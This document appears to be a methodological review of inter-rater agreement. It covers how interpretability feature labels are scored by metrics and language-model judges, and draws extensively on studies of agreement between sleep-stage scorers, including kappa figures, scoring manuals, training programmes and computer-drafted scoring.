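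Of the 18 metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues examined, only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the Jaccard index and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation passed on a random sample of inputs but failed when half the sample were the strongest activations, which is how OpenAI chose its texts for simulation. This problem is even worse in many studies with human raters, which show raters only the images that activate the feature most and ask whether the label fits. That measures recall alone, so for a feature that responds to dogs, the label "animal" can score as well as "dog".

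Oikarinen and colleagues then used neurons whose correct labels they knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. They checked how well each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect result. Correlation did best, at 0.88, but reached only 0.66 with the sample of strong and random inputs. These tests can reveal a metric that favours labels that are too broad or too narrow, but not a bad judge, since they rely on somebody already knowing which inputs fit the label.

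### Separating kinds of failure

A researcher can't tell from a single low score what to fix. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) divides the evaluation into four scores, including the purity score that van der Ben and colleagues later used.

| Score | Question | Likely problem if it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Is the feature more active on new texts written from the label than on ordinary text? | The label is imprecise or wrong |
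| Responsiveness | In ordinary text, is the feature more active where the label clearly fits? | The label is too broad or wrong |
| Purity | Does the label fit the windows with the strongest activity? | The feature has other meanings |
| Faithfulness | Does changing the feature's activity make the network write more about the concept? | The feature has little effect on the output |

One feature in the paper activates on phrases like "under her belt", but its label was just "belt". A model that writes new texts from this label will produce sentences about trousers and seat belts, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because the windows that activate the feature contain the word "belt", so a researcher who looked only at those two scores would miss the problem.

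A high simulation score also doesn't guarantee that a label does well on other measures. Among labels for neurons in Llama 3.1, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the average label, and worse purity.

FADE depends heavily on one language model, which writes the texts for clarity and rates the windows for the other scores. If the model misinterprets a label, several scores may be wrong at once. The faithfulness score also misses features that suppress a concept. GPT-4o mini, the study's usual judge, agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the windows that GPT-4o rated a clear misfit and 79% of those it rated a clear fit, but on only 45% of those it rated a partial fit. Responsiveness and purity leave out partial fits, which makes the scores cleaner but removes the cases on which judges most often differ.

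None of the four scores directly tests whether a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones. McCann proposes a *discrimination score* to test this. A judge compares two windows, one where only the labelled feature is active and one where only a similar feature is, and should judge that the label fits the first better. A label such as "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against another plural-noun feature, however well it did on detection. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, the test takes about 32 times as much computation as detection. McCann has not yet run it, but it would be practical for the few features that matter to a conclusion.

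### Agreement on flawed items

These problems also affect studies of agreement. Suppose two judges rate Neuronpedia's items without using the label, one following the centre mark and the other the number of marks. If each is equally accurate on active and inactive windows and their errors are independent, kappa between them will be about 0.85, which is "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale.

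Shuffling the labels can show whether a judge's answers depend on the label, if the researcher compares each judge's answers with the real label to the same judge's answers with the shuffled one. If the two labels are unrelated, kappa between those sets of answers should be near 0. If it stays high, the judge is responding to something else in the items, and its agreement with other judges is no evidence about the label. High agreement between two judges after shuffling isn't a bad sign, because careful judges may agree about which windows fit the wrong label.

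## Studies in which several scorers stage the same night of sleep

A sleep recording has no marks that could give away the answer, unlike the windows in a fuzzing test. So if two scorers agree, their agreement must come from the recording or from what they have learned. Studies that give the same nights to several scorers can partly separate these two sources.

### Ten scorers and 50 nights

Nikkonen and colleagues recorded one night of sleep from each of 50 people at Reykjavik University in 2021 for the Sleep Revolution project. About four in five were at risk of sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep), insomnia or restless legs. Ten experienced scorers from seven sleep centres, six in Europe and one in Australia, each staged all 50 nights. They used the same software and version of the AASM manual, and were told not to depart from the manual.

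Ten scorers staged roughly 48,600 epochs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. Pairs of scorers agreed on 79% of epochs on average. All ten agreed on 48%, but unanimity tends to fall as a panel grows, so this figure is hard to compare with results from smaller panels.

Agreement depended heavily on the stage, with a kappa of 0.86 for REM and 0.41 for N1. The majority chose N1 for about 3,300 epochs, and all ten scorers agreed on just 141 of them. For each of the other stages, all ten agreed on roughly half of the epochs that the majority assigned to that stage.

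N1 is hard to score partly because its main sign is the disappearance of the alpha rhythm. About 10% of people show no alpha rhythm when they close their eyes, so scorers can't use this sign for them. N1 also tends to come in short stretches, so much of it is close to a change of stage, where one epoch may contain two stages.

Changes of sleep stage explain only some of the disagreement. Agreement was lower on nights with more changes, but Nikkonen and colleagues found only a weak link between how often a sleeper moved between N2 and N3 and how often the scorers disagreed about those two stages. The same was true of wake and N1. According to *Interrater agreement between American and Chinese sleep centers* (2019), an earlier study had expected low agreement at changes of stage in general but found it only between N2 and REM. The scorers' tiredness doesn't seem to explain the disagreement,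 since agreement was no worse at the end of a recording than at the beginning.

A larger cause is visible in the scorers' totals. For each stage, the table gives the lowest and highest average time per night assigned by any one scorer.

| Stage | Fewest minutes per night | Most minutes per night |
|---|---|---|
| Wake | 39 (scorer 8) | 76 (scorer 10) |
| N1 | 20 (scorer 3) | 60 (scorer 8) |
| N2 | 164 (scorer 1) | 232 (scorer 3) |
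| N3 | 53 (scorer 10) | 127 (scorer 9) |
| REM | 78 (scorer 9) | 98 (scorer 2) |

Scorers 9 and 10 also had the lowest kappa of any pair, 0.58. Their N3 totals differ by 15% of all epochs, so scorer 9 must have labeled at least that share N3 when scorer 10 chose another stage. Their kappa and totals imply that they disagreed on about 31% of epochs, so the boundary of N3 accounts for about half of their disagreement. Nikkonen and colleagues suggest that some scorers add up the exact length of the slow waves while others go by the general look of the epoch. The two annotators who judged relations between concepts for Liu and colleagues probably differed in a similar way, each applying a consistent boundary but in a different place.

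### Earlier studies and the meta-analysis

These results are typical of scorers from different centres. In *Interobserver agreement among sleep scorers from different centers in a large dataset* (Norman, Pal and colleagues, 2000), five technologists staged 62 nights under the 1968 rules. They agreed on 73% of epochs on average, with a range of 67% to 82%. In *Agreement in the Scoring of Respiratory Events and Sleep* (Magalang, Chen and colleagues, 2013), one technologist at each of nine centres around the world staged the same 15 nights in the local software. *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 11 studies.

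| Kappa | Nikkonen and colleagues | Magalang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Wake | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| N1 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| N2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| N3 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| REM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

N1 has by far the lowest kappa in every column. In the meta-analysis, the overall kappa is higher than the kappa for any single stage. That can't happen within one set of ratings, because the overall kappa is a weighted average of the kappas for each stage against the rest. *Polysomnography in Transition*, a review of sleep recording, gives the likely explanation. Seven of the 11 studies supplied the overall figure, and the other four supplied the figures for single stages. The overall kappa of 0.76 and the N1 kappa of 0.24 therefore describe different scorers and patients.

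Most of the disagreement is about how deeply someone is sleeping. When Magalang and colleagues treated N1, N2 and N3 as a single stage, the kappa for that stage was 0.77, higher than for any of the three separately. Combining only N1 and N2 helps less, because scorers still disagree over whether the person is awake or in N1. In the Sleep Revolution study, the combined stage had a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for N2 alone.

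Some studies report agreement with the majority, which is usually higher than agreement between two scorers because a majority vote removes some of the noise in single answers and includes each scorer's own vote. Nikkonen and colleagues found 86% agreement with the majority and 79% between two scorers. *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* (2013) compared more than 2,500 scorers with the majority, using 1,800 epochs from nine recordings. Agreement was 82.6% overall, 63% for N1 and 67.4% for N3. Because the 82.6% is agreement with a majority, it does not show an improvement on the 73% that Norman and colleagues measured between scorers.

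### Shared training, patients and procedure

Three centres in the Sleep Revolution study supplied two scorers each. The three same-centre pairs had kappas of 0.78, 0.79 and 0.85, the highest of all 45 pairs. If the centre made no difference, the chance of these three pairs ranking highest would be about 1 in 3,000. All ten scorers had the same manual and software, so people who work together must share something else, presumably habits of interpretation that the manual doesn't settle. Norman and colleagues also concluded that scorers in different laboratories agree less than scorers in the same laboratory can.

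Agreement was much higher in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* (Choi, Ha and colleagues, 2026), in which three experts staged 30 nights from one hospital in South Korea. Kappa was 0.932 overall and 0.867 for N1. The 95% interval for the overall kappa, from 0.928 to 0.936, is probably too narrow, because it seems to treat the 28,291 epochs from 30 sleepers as independent. Even with a much wider interval, the result would be far above 0.71.

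Easier patients can't be the main reason. Choi and colleagues found lower agreement in patients with severe apnoea, whose sleep is broken by constant awakenings, but the kappa for this group was still 0.859, slightly higher than for the best pair in the Sleep Revolution study. The mix of patients does matter within a study. Norman and colleagues found 76% agreement on healthy sleepers and 71% on people with breathing disorders. Intensive care is probably an extreme case, since Reinke, van der Heide and colleagues note in *Inter-rater disagreement in manual scoring of intensive care unit sleep data* (2025) that most sleep studies of critically ill patients report difficulties with recording and scoring.

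A little of the gap may come from how the two studies handled time awake. Nikkonen and colleagues cut the long stretches of wakefulness before and after sleep, which are easy to score and would have raised agreement. Choi and colleagues do not describe doing this, but including those stretches would do little to raise agreement on N1.

The remaining explanation is training. Choi's three scorers attended a joint session on the manual before they began, to align their criteria. They also shared an institutional background and regularly took part in quality programmes, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their result may be an upper limit rather than typical of routine practice. In the Sleep Revolution study, pairs from one centre averaged 0.81, almost halfway from 0.71 to 0.93. The rest of the gap could come from the joint session, the quality programmes or the particular people, and one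 study of three scorers can't separate these.

The Sleep Heart Health Study, a large American study of sleep and heart disease, had strict procedures for its scorers. According to its *Quality assurance and control*, scorers held meetings and kept printed copies of problem epochs. The chief technologist tracked each scorer's average results and reviewed the records of anyone who differed by more than 15%. A scorer who deviated from the consensus by more than 10% in three exercises in a row had to retrain. *Reliability of scoring respiratory disturbance indices and sleep staging* reports kappas above 0.80 between these scorers.

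Such rules keep scorers consistent with one another, but they also require a scorer who departs from the consensus to retrain, even when the consensus is wrong. The high agreement within a centre may therefore partly reflect local conventions.

Company affiliations are common in this literature. The Korean study has four co-authors, one of whom works for HoneyNaps, which sells AI software for sleep analysis, and the paper recommends such software. Such a company would gain more from evidence that human scorers disagree, so its interests don't explain a kappa of 0.932.

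### Slips, personal bias and equivocal epochs

Scorers may stage an epoch differently because one of them was careless, because they apply different rules, or because the epoch is ambiguous. The level of agreement between scorers isn't enough to distinguish these causes, so researchers need each scorer to judge the same epochs more than once.

The Sleep Heart Health Study measured the reliability of four scorers over time, using four to ten patients for each scorer (SHHS, 2001). The reliability coefficients ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 for the share of the night spent in REM, and from 0.52 to 0.87 for the share spent in N1, then called stage 1. The scorers were therefore least consistent with themselves on N1, which is also the stage that scorers in other studies disagree on most.

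Repeating the task with different recordings is less informative. In *Exploring scoring methods for research studies*, agreement between individual experts and an automatic program fell from a kappa of 0.75 on one set of nights to 0.70 on another set that the experts scored a few weeks later. The study takes this as evidence that the experts' scoring changed, since the program's method can't change. But the second set may have been harder for the program or the experts.

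*Staging Sleep in Polysomnograms* (Younes, Raneri and Hanly, 2016) reports the most useful experiment. Two experienced technologists staged 56 nights. Months later, the researchers showed them where they had differed, and each revised their own scoring. An automatic program then staged the nights, and each technologist corrected its output epoch by epoch. Every epoch therefore had six human answers, three from each technologist. The table gives an invented example of each pattern of answers and the share of epochs that showed it in the study.

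| Type | Technologist A | Technologist B | Share of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | N1, N2, N2 | N2, N2, N2 | Under 2% |
| Personal bias | N3, N3, N3 | N2, N2, N2 | 3.5% |
| Equivocal | N1, N2, N1 | N2, N2, N1 | 28% |

A slip is an isolated answer that the scorer changes on a second look. Bias appears when each scorer is consistent but the two disagree. If the scorers contradict themselves as well as each other, the most likely reason is that the epoch has signs of more than one stage. All six answers were the same on the remaining two thirds of epochs. On average, 28% of epochs were equivocal, but the share varied widely between patients and was 76% in one of them.

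In the first round, the technologists agreed on 79% of epochs. The revision changed about 40 epochs a night but left agreement at 78%, as we would expect if most of the disputed epochs had no clearly right answer. On about 92 epochs a night, the two agreed at first but at least one later changed the answer. A study with a single round would have counted all of these as clear cases.

When the technologists corrected the program's output, they agreed on 86.5% of epochs. The program may have helped them apply the rules more consistently. But they also started from the same proposed answer, and leaving a doubtful epoch unchanged takes less effort than changing it. Two technologists who left every epoch unchanged would have agreed on 100%. The increase in agreement therefore doesn't show that the scoring became more accurate. Younes also has an interest in the question, since *The case for using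 digital EEG analysis in clinical sleep medicine* (2017) lists Younes's affiliation with YRT, a company that develops automatic sleep scoring.

The 28% share of equivocal epochs is uncertain because the three rounds were not independent repeats. The feedback or the program's proposal may have changed some answers, which would make the share too high. But an ambiguous epoch can get the same answer six times by chance, so the share could also be too low.

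The 3.5% for bias probably understates the influence of personal habits. Suppose technologist A scores borderline epochs as N3 80% of the time and technologist B 20% of the time. A will report four times as much N3 from these epochs as B. But if their answers are independent from round to round, on only about 26% of the epochs will each give one answer in all three rounds and disagree with the other. Most of the rest will count as equivocal. Bias and ambiguity therefore overlap, because a scorer's habits have the most influence when the recording is ambiguous.

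This helps reconcile the experiment with the Sleep Revolution study, which places more emphasis on different interpretations of the rules. The size of the bias also depends on the pair of scorers. Scorers 9 and 10 disagreed over the boundary of N3 alone on at least 15% of epochs, so the 3.5% from one pair of technologists is not a general figure.

### The effect on one patient's results

*Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep* (Anderer, Ross and colleagues, 2023) describes a night of sleep that twelve experts staged independently for the same patient, a 76-year-old man with sleep apnoea. The experts scored between 23.5 and 134 minutes of N1, and between 0 and 67 minutes of N3. Total sleep time varied much less in proportion, from 348 to 408 minutes. Anderer and colleagues work for Philips, which sells an automatic scoring system, and the example favours their argument for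 such systems. However, the ranges were nearly as wide on average over the ten patients in the same dataset (29 to 127 minutes of N1, and 7 to 56 minutes of N3).

Younes, Kuna and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine Rules*, found the same problem in a larger group. Ten technologists, two from each of five academic laboratories, staged the nights of 70 women. For each woman, the researchers measured the difference between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ten technologists' results for each stage. The difference averaged 11% of total sleep time for N1 and 14% for N3. In a night with 400 minutes of sleep, that is about 44 minutes of N1 and 56 minutes of N3. The largest difference for N1 was 39%, which would be more than two and a half hours of the same night.

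Anderer and colleagues cite this study as finding average N1 times from 16 to 155 minutes. Those times are 4% and 39% of a night of about 400 minutes, and 4% and 39% are the study's smallest and largest differences between scorers for a single patient. Anderer and colleagues therefore seem to have mistaken differences between scorers for amounts of sleep.

Younes and colleagues also compared the technologists' answers with computer measurements of slow waves. The 20% threshold for N3 equals six seconds, but the technologists scored N3 at measured durations from three to 17 seconds. A precise threshold does little to make scoring consistent if people estimate by eye the quantity it applies to. Some of the variation may come from differences in the display. *Agreement in Computer-Assisted Manual Scoring of Polysomnograms across Sleep Centers* (Kuna, Benca and colleagues, 2013) describes what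 appears to be the same panel, and each centre in it used its own software.

How much disagreement between scorers matters depends on what the results are used for. Doctors diagnose sleep apnoea mainly from the number of breathing events per hour, and for that number Magalang and colleagues found an ICC of 0.95 between centres. But a patient who wants to know whether they get enough deep sleep could get opposite answers from two well-trained technologists.

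### Designing agreement studies for feature labels

An overall kappa for feature labels could hide poor agreement on one category, as the overall 0.71 for sleep staging hides the 0.41 for N1. If raters sort labels or windows into several categories, researchers should report a kappa for each category against the rest, and each rater's totals. Recalculating agreement with neighbouring categories merged, as Magalang and colleagues did, can also show which distinction causes the disagreement.

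For yes-or-no answers, the kappas for "yes" and "no" are always identical, so it would be more useful to break agreement down by type of item, for example by how strongly the feature is active or by whether the label describes grammar, a topic or a function. Agreement may well be lowest for windows with weak activity, as it is for stage N1 in sleep scoring.

Two interpretability researchers from one laboratory are like two scorers from one sleep centre, and the same is probably true of two judges built on the same language model. Their agreement with each other is likely to overestimate how well they would agree with an outsider. A study with two raters from each of several groups could report agreement within and between groups separately. If agreement is much higher within groups, the written instructions leave out something that each group has settled for itself.

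Raters should also judge some items more than once, under better conditions than in the experiment by Younes, Raneri and Hanly. People should judge the items again weeks later, in a new order, without feedback or a proposed answer. A language model set to always choose its most likely answer will usually give the same answer again, even on ambiguous windows. To find those windows, researchers need to let the model sample its answers or vary the order of the items.

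Three runs may not be enough to show that a judge's answers vary. If a judge accepts a window 80% of the time, it will give the same answer in all three runs about half the time, so the researcher would miss about half of such windows. With five runs, the researcher would find about two thirds of them.

The pattern of answers suggests how to handle a disagreement. If one judge gives a single odd answer, outvoting it is reasonable. If two judges are each consistent but disagree, the label needs a more precise definition, such as whether "refunds of money" includes store credit. If both keep changing their answers, the window is probably equivocal, and recording that is more accurate than forcing a yes or no.

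## What new rules, training and computer assistance did to agreement in sleep scoring

Sleep researchers also first tried a more precise definition, and later added regular tests for scorers and help from computer programs. Agreement rose in several studies of these remedies, but it is much harder to show that the remedy caused the rise or that the scoring became more accurate.

### The manuals of 1968 and 2007

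Sleep researchers met in 1960 to adopt a standard scoring system but got caught up in discussing their latest results and didn't adopt one, according to the foreword to *A Manual of Standardized Terminology, Techniques and Scoring System for Sleep Stages* (Rechtschaffen and Kales, 1968). A 1967 study revived the plan by finding that the scoring of certain stages was seriously unreliable. The manual's committee left it to later studies to measure how much common rules would improve reliability.

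The committee also settled what to call the stages. Until then, researchers had used "light sleep" for stage 2, for the deeper stages 3 and 4, and for REM sleep. The manual lists more than 30 such terms that researchers should stop using. Standard names were useful whether or not they made anyone better at recognising the stages, because two scorers can't compare their results if they use one name for different stages.

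The 2007 manual changed the stages, the evidence and some of the boundaries.

| | 1968 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Wake, 1, 2, 3, 4, REM, and "movement time" | Wake, N1, N2, N3, REM |
| Slow waves | Stage 3 from 20% to 50% of the epoch, stage 4 above 50% | N3 from 20% upwards |
| Position of the scalp electrodes | Centre | Front, centre and back |
| Sleep spindles | 12–14 waves a second | 11–16 waves a second |
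| Arousals that can end a stretch of stage 2 | Those with a rise in muscle tone | Those visible in the brain waves, with or without a rise in muscle tone |
| Epoch | One page of paper, usually 20 or 30 seconds | 30 seconds |

The detailed rules in the 1968 manual already set measurable boundaries for stages 3 and 4, given as percentages, although its overview describes the stages as having "moderate" and "large amounts" of slow waves. The 2007 manual removed the boundary at 50% and kept the one at 20%, which scorers still find hard to apply by eye.

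The change of electrodes gave scorers more to look at. *The visual scoring of sleep in adults* (2007), which explains the reasons for the new staging rules, reports that K-complexes and slow waves are strongest at the front of the head. Rechtschaffen and Kales knew that alpha rhythm is clearer at the back, but they chose a central position that picked up everything adequately because many laboratories could spare only one channel for brain waves.

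The 2007 manual also dropped movement time, a category for epochs in which the sleeper's movements obscured most of the recording. Neither manual has a category for an epoch whose recording is clear but whose stage is ambiguous.

### How much the new rules helped

*Interrater reliability for sleep scoring* (Danker-Hopfe, Anderer and colleagues, 2009) made the most direct comparison. It used scorings of the same 72 nights under both manuals, 56 from healthy people and 16 from people with sleep disorders. Kappa was 0.68 under the old rules and 0.76 under the new ones. Later papers, such as *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, cite these numbers as evidence that the new rules improved agreement.

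They usually leave out the raw agreement, which rose only from 80.6% to 82.0%. The four figures don't fit together. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement that each pair of figures implies:

pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ)

Chance agreement comes out at 0.25 for the new rules and 0.39 for the old ones. It depends only on how often the scorers use each stage, and they scored the same nights under both sets of rules. With a typical mix of stages, 0.25 means that about 40% of epochs are in stage 2, while 0.39 would require nearly 60%. The change of rules can't plausibly have moved that many epochs. If chance agreement was about 0.25 under both manuals, the old kappa should have been 0.74, and kappa improved by about 0.02 rather than 0.08.

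The 0.68 may come from an older study. In *Interrater reliability between scorers from eight European sleep laboratories*, Danker-Hopfe, Kunz and colleagues (2004) found a kappa of 0.6816 under the 1968 rules, with raw agreement of 76.8%. Those two figures are consistent with each other, given chance agreement of 0.27. The 2009 abstract may pair the older kappa with a newer percentage. That is only a guess, but the gain of 0.08 shouldn't be used to measure the effect of the new rules.

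Merging stages 3 and 4 also makes the comparison harder to interpret. If two scorers disagree on 5% of epochs only because one chose stage 3 and the other stage 4, merging the stages raises their agreement by five points with no change in how they score. The 2004 study had already combined the two stages before calculating its kappa. If the 2009 study did the same, merging did not contribute to the reported gain. If it kept them apart, merging could account for all of the 1.4 points, and the other changes may have had no effect or reduced agreement. Anyone with the original scorings could settle this by merging the stages in the old scores and recalculating agreement.

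Danker-Hopfe and colleagues credit the improvement to the extra electrodes rather than to clearer wording. Agreement rose for every stage except N2, and they attribute the fall there to the new rule about arousals. This is plausible, because scorers often disagree about whether a brief change in the brain waves is an arousal, and under the new rule that judgement can change the stage of the following epochs.

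Later studies don't suggest a large improvement either. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence* reports kappas of 0.63 to 0.76 under the new rules, a range that includes the 0.68 from the eight European laboratories under the old rules. In *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system*, two experts who staged the sleep of people with suspected sleep disorders had a kappa of 0.70. But differences between patients can easily hide an effect of the rules in such comparisons. In the 2004 study, kappa ranged from 0.61 for people with Parkinson's disease to 0.82 for people with generalized anxiety disorder.

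Choi and colleagues attribute their kappa of 0.93 to rigorous use of the current criteria. But the ten scorers in the Sleep Revolution study were also told to follow the manual strictly, and their kappa was 0.71, so the text of the rules doesn't explain the difference.

Later versions of the manual have kept the five stages and the 30-second epoch. The best-known revision, in 2012, redefined hypopneas (periods of shallow breathing) but didn't change the boundaries of N1 and N3. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence* quotes the task force behind the 2007 rules as saying that "no visual-based scoring system will ever be perfect".

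Researchers who revise the categories or instructions for feature labels can avoid the confusion over the 2007 manual by having the same raters apply both versions to the same windows, with half the raters starting on each version. If the new version merges categories, they should also merge those categories in the old answers before comparing the two sets, so that they attribute only the remaining difference to the wording.

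They should also report what information the merger lost. For example, 11 of the 12 disagreements about relations in the study by Liu and colleagues were between the same two categories, so merging these would raise raw agreement from 70% to 97.5%. But if the two categories were Equivalent and Shift, the merged label would no longer show whether a feature links two different concepts or repeats one, which is what the relation labels were meant to record.

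### Monthly tests for scorers

The AASM's Inter-Scorer Reliability programme gives scorers regular practice with feedback. According to the *Inter-scorer Reliability (ISR) Fact Sheet*, the academy posts 200 epochs each month. Technologists at the participating laboratories stage them all and mark breathing events, leg movements and arousals, then receive a report of their percentage agreement with a reference answer.

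AASM's *Sleep ISR Record Selection & Scoring Process* describes how a panel of three physicians and two technologists produces that answer. Each member scores the recording, then the panel meets to agree on one stage for each epoch. One of the panel's co-chairs makes a video and a quiz to explain the reasoning.

Richard Rosenberg, who developed the programme with Steve Van Hout, recalls in an essay for AAST, an association of sleep technologists, that he at first appointed himself as the expert who set the reference answers. Van Hout had put a feedback button on the scoring page, and most of the messages sent through it were disagreements. Rosenberg then recruited experienced colleagues to help determine the correct score.

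Sleep laboratories have a practical reason to take part in the academy's programme, because doing so satisfies an accreditation requirement. AASM's *Standards for Accreditation* (2026) requires an accredited laboratory to compare each of its scorers, even a technologist who scores a single record, with its director or another board-certified sleep specialist. Every quarter, both score 200 consecutive epochs from each of three recordings. That is 2,400 epochs a year, or about three nights of sleep. Scorers may not see the specialist's answers or one another's. The laboratory sets its own minimum for percentage agreement and has to plan a remedy for anyone who falls below it.

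A laboratory that uses its own director as the reference checks whether its scorers follow local habits. Scorers from one centre agree with each other more than with outsiders, so they could pass this check every quarter while drifting from other laboratories. The shared programme is better in this respect because everyone receives the same recordings and reference.

Percentage agreement is also a weak test of how well technologists score the difficult stages. *Automated Analysis of the AASM Inter-Scorer Reliability Gold Standard Polysomnogram Dataset* (Tripathi, Nasiri and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,400 epochs from 57 of the programme's recordings. About 61% were N2 and only 6% were N1. A technologist who scored every epoch as N2 would agree with the panel 61% of the time, with a kappa of 0. One who never scored N1 but matched the panel on every other epoch would reach 94% and probably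 satisfy any laboratory's minimum. Reporting agreement separately for each stage would reveal both problems.

### Whether the tests improve scoring

Rosenberg and Van Hout's *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* gives a snapshot of agreement but doesn't test the effect of training. Scorers often departed from the majority, especially on N1. Inexperience doesn't explain this, because Rosenberg reports that more than 90% of the users had worked as sleep technologists for at least three years. Scorers had particular trouble with the last epoch of wakefulness before sleep, the first N2 after N1 and the first REM after N2. Rosenberg and Van Hout suggested changing the rules for such transitions, which suggests they didn't think practice alone would solve the problem.

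A technologist can also get a higher score on this kind of test without getting better at recognising sleep. Suppose that 28% of epochs are equivocal, as in the experiment by Younes, Raneri and Hanly, and that the technologist matches the reference panel on all the clear epochs and half of the equivocal ones. Agreement is then 86%. If the technologist learns which way the panel usually leans and matches it on 80% of the equivocal epochs, agreement rises to 94%. The equivocal epochs are no clearer than before, and another panel might have leaned the other way.

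Learning a convention can still be worthwhile. A hospital that compares a patient's N3 this year with last year's needs both scorers to draw the boundary in the same place, even if it is arbitrary. But a scorer who notices something that the majority missed loses marks for it, so a high score is evidence of agreement with the majority, and of accuracy only if the majority is right. Several members of the programme's panel also belong to the group whose scorings AASM uses to certify automatic software, so the same few people can influence scoring in more than one way.

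There seems to be no controlled study of whether taking part in the programme improves scoring. On its website, AASM quotes users who believe that it made them better technologists, but people who practise every month and get feedback would probably believe this whether or not their scoring had improved.

The study by Tripathi and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. An average of 6,818 of the programme's users scored each epoch, and their most common answer matched the panel's on 93.5% of epochs, with a kappa of 0.88. Three experienced technicians from a university sleep laboratory, who scored the same epochs for the study, had kappas of 0.57, 0.69 and 0.80 with the panel. However, individual slips hardly affect the most common of thousands of answers, so it should agree with the panel better than a single technician does even if the users had learned nothing from the feedback.

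A fairer comparison is between individuals. The three technicians agreed with the panel on 82.2% of epochs on average, almost the same as the 82.6% agreement between individual users of the programme and their majority in 2013. This gives no sign of a benefit from taking part, but the comparison is rough because the recordings and references differ and the three technicians may have used the programme themselves.

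Training often comes with other changes. *Infant polysomnography reliability* describes how scorers were prepared for a study of home monitoring at several American centres. The kappas for sleep states in the first set of recordings were between 0.45 and 0.58, so the researchers reviewed the disagreements and rewrote the ambiguous criteria. The trained scorers then scored a second set of recordings. Any change in agreement between the two sets could come from the training, the new criteria or the recordings.

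The academy could test its own programme quite easily by giving half of the new users feedback from the start and the other half only after six months, then comparing the two groups on recordings that neither has seen. To find out whether the first group had learned more than the panel's habits, it could also measure their agreement with experienced scorers who had never seen the panel's explanations.

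People who judge feature labels could get better feedback when they predict where a feature is active, because its recorded activity shows whether they were right, not just whether a panel agrees with them. No such record exists for whether store credit fits the label "refunds of money", so feedback on that judgement can only teach a convention, which the instructions should state openly.

When the judge is a language model, the closest equivalent to training is adding worked examples to its instructions. Researchers can measure the effect more cleanly than with people, because they can run the judge on the same windows with and without the examples, and the first run doesn't affect the second. The examples and the test answers should come from different panels and different features. Otherwise, an increase in agreement may only reflect one panel's preferences, carried over from the examples.

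### Measurements and drafts from a computer

A program can help a scorer by measuring something hard to estimate by eye, or by proposing a complete set of stages for the scorer to correct. Both kinds of help raise agreement, partly because they give the scorers the same information.

Younes and Hanly (2016) argue in *Minimizing Interrater Variability in Staging Sleep by Use of Computer-Derived Features* that most disagreements arise from three judgements: whether a pattern of wakefulness lasts more than 15 seconds, whether a spindle or K-complex is present, and whether slow waves last more than six seconds. They used a program's measurements of sleep depth and slow waves, and the spindles and K-complexes it had found, to separately modify the scores of the two technologists who had staged 56 nights and revised their own work. Agreement between the two sets of scores rose from 78.9% to 96.5%.

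Some of that rise was inevitable, because two technologists who use the same measurement to decide an epoch will agree on it whether the measurement is right or wrong. They would also have agreed if they had settled each disputed epoch with the same coin toss, recorded in advance.

Younes and Hanly therefore also counted errors, which they defined as changes to a stage that no scorer had chosen for that epoch in any of seven scoring sessions. They found such errors in about 7% of epochs. Random choice among the five stages would have produced far more, so the measurements are clearly related to what scorers see. However, the definition is lenient. If one technologist once scored an equivocal epoch as N1 and everyone else scored it as N2, neither stage can count as an error. In three of the seven sessions, scorers also edited an automatic program's output instead of scoring from scratch, so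 a stage that the program proposed and one editor left in place would count as a human choice.

*Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times* (Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman, 2022) tested complete drafts. Twelve technicians from one Dutch sleep centre staged five nights by hand. At least four months later, they staged the same nights again by correcting a program's draft, without knowing they had seen the recordings before. They also did three other tasks the same way, each on five different nights.

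| Task | Kappa by hand | Kappa with a draft | Minutes by hand | Minutes with a draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages | 0.76 | 0.80 | 33 | 25 |
| Leg movements | 0.72 | 0.91 | 45 | 19 |
| Breathing events | 0.55 | 0.66 | 24 | 15 |
| Arousals | 0.58 | 0.65 | 28 | 22 |

The drafts save a useful amount of time. The evidence that they raise agreement is fairly good, because agreement improved in all four tasks. But it is weaker than the very small p-values suggest, because the tests treat 330 pairs of scorings as independent when they come from 12 people and five nights. The scorers always worked by hand first, so practice or a change of habits at the centre could have contributed to the improvement. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman acknowledge that a random order would have been better.

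Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better diagnosis. People who correct a draft tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call *anchoring*, so two scorers may agree only because they started from the same draft.

A simple model shows how little of this it takes. Suppose each scorer leaves a random share *s* of the draft unexamined and scores the rest as if there were no draft. Suppose also that the draft matches each scorer as well as the scorers match each other. On the share *s*² of epochs that both leave alone, they always agree. On all the others, they agree as often as before. Kappa then becomes

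κ′ = κ + (1 − κ)s²

Going from 0.76 to 0.80 requires an *s* of about 0.4. The whole improvement in sleep staging could therefore have come from technicians simply accepting the draft for about 40% of epochs and learning nothing from it. The study doesn't show that they did this, but its agreement figures can't rule it out.

In an earlier study that Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman review, two experts edited a program's draft. They changed only 4% of the epochs on average, and kappa between them rose from 0.76 to 0.99. Two people who each change 4% of the same draft can disagree on at most 8% of it. But in two other studies in the review, scorers who edited automatic output reached kappas of only about 0.6.

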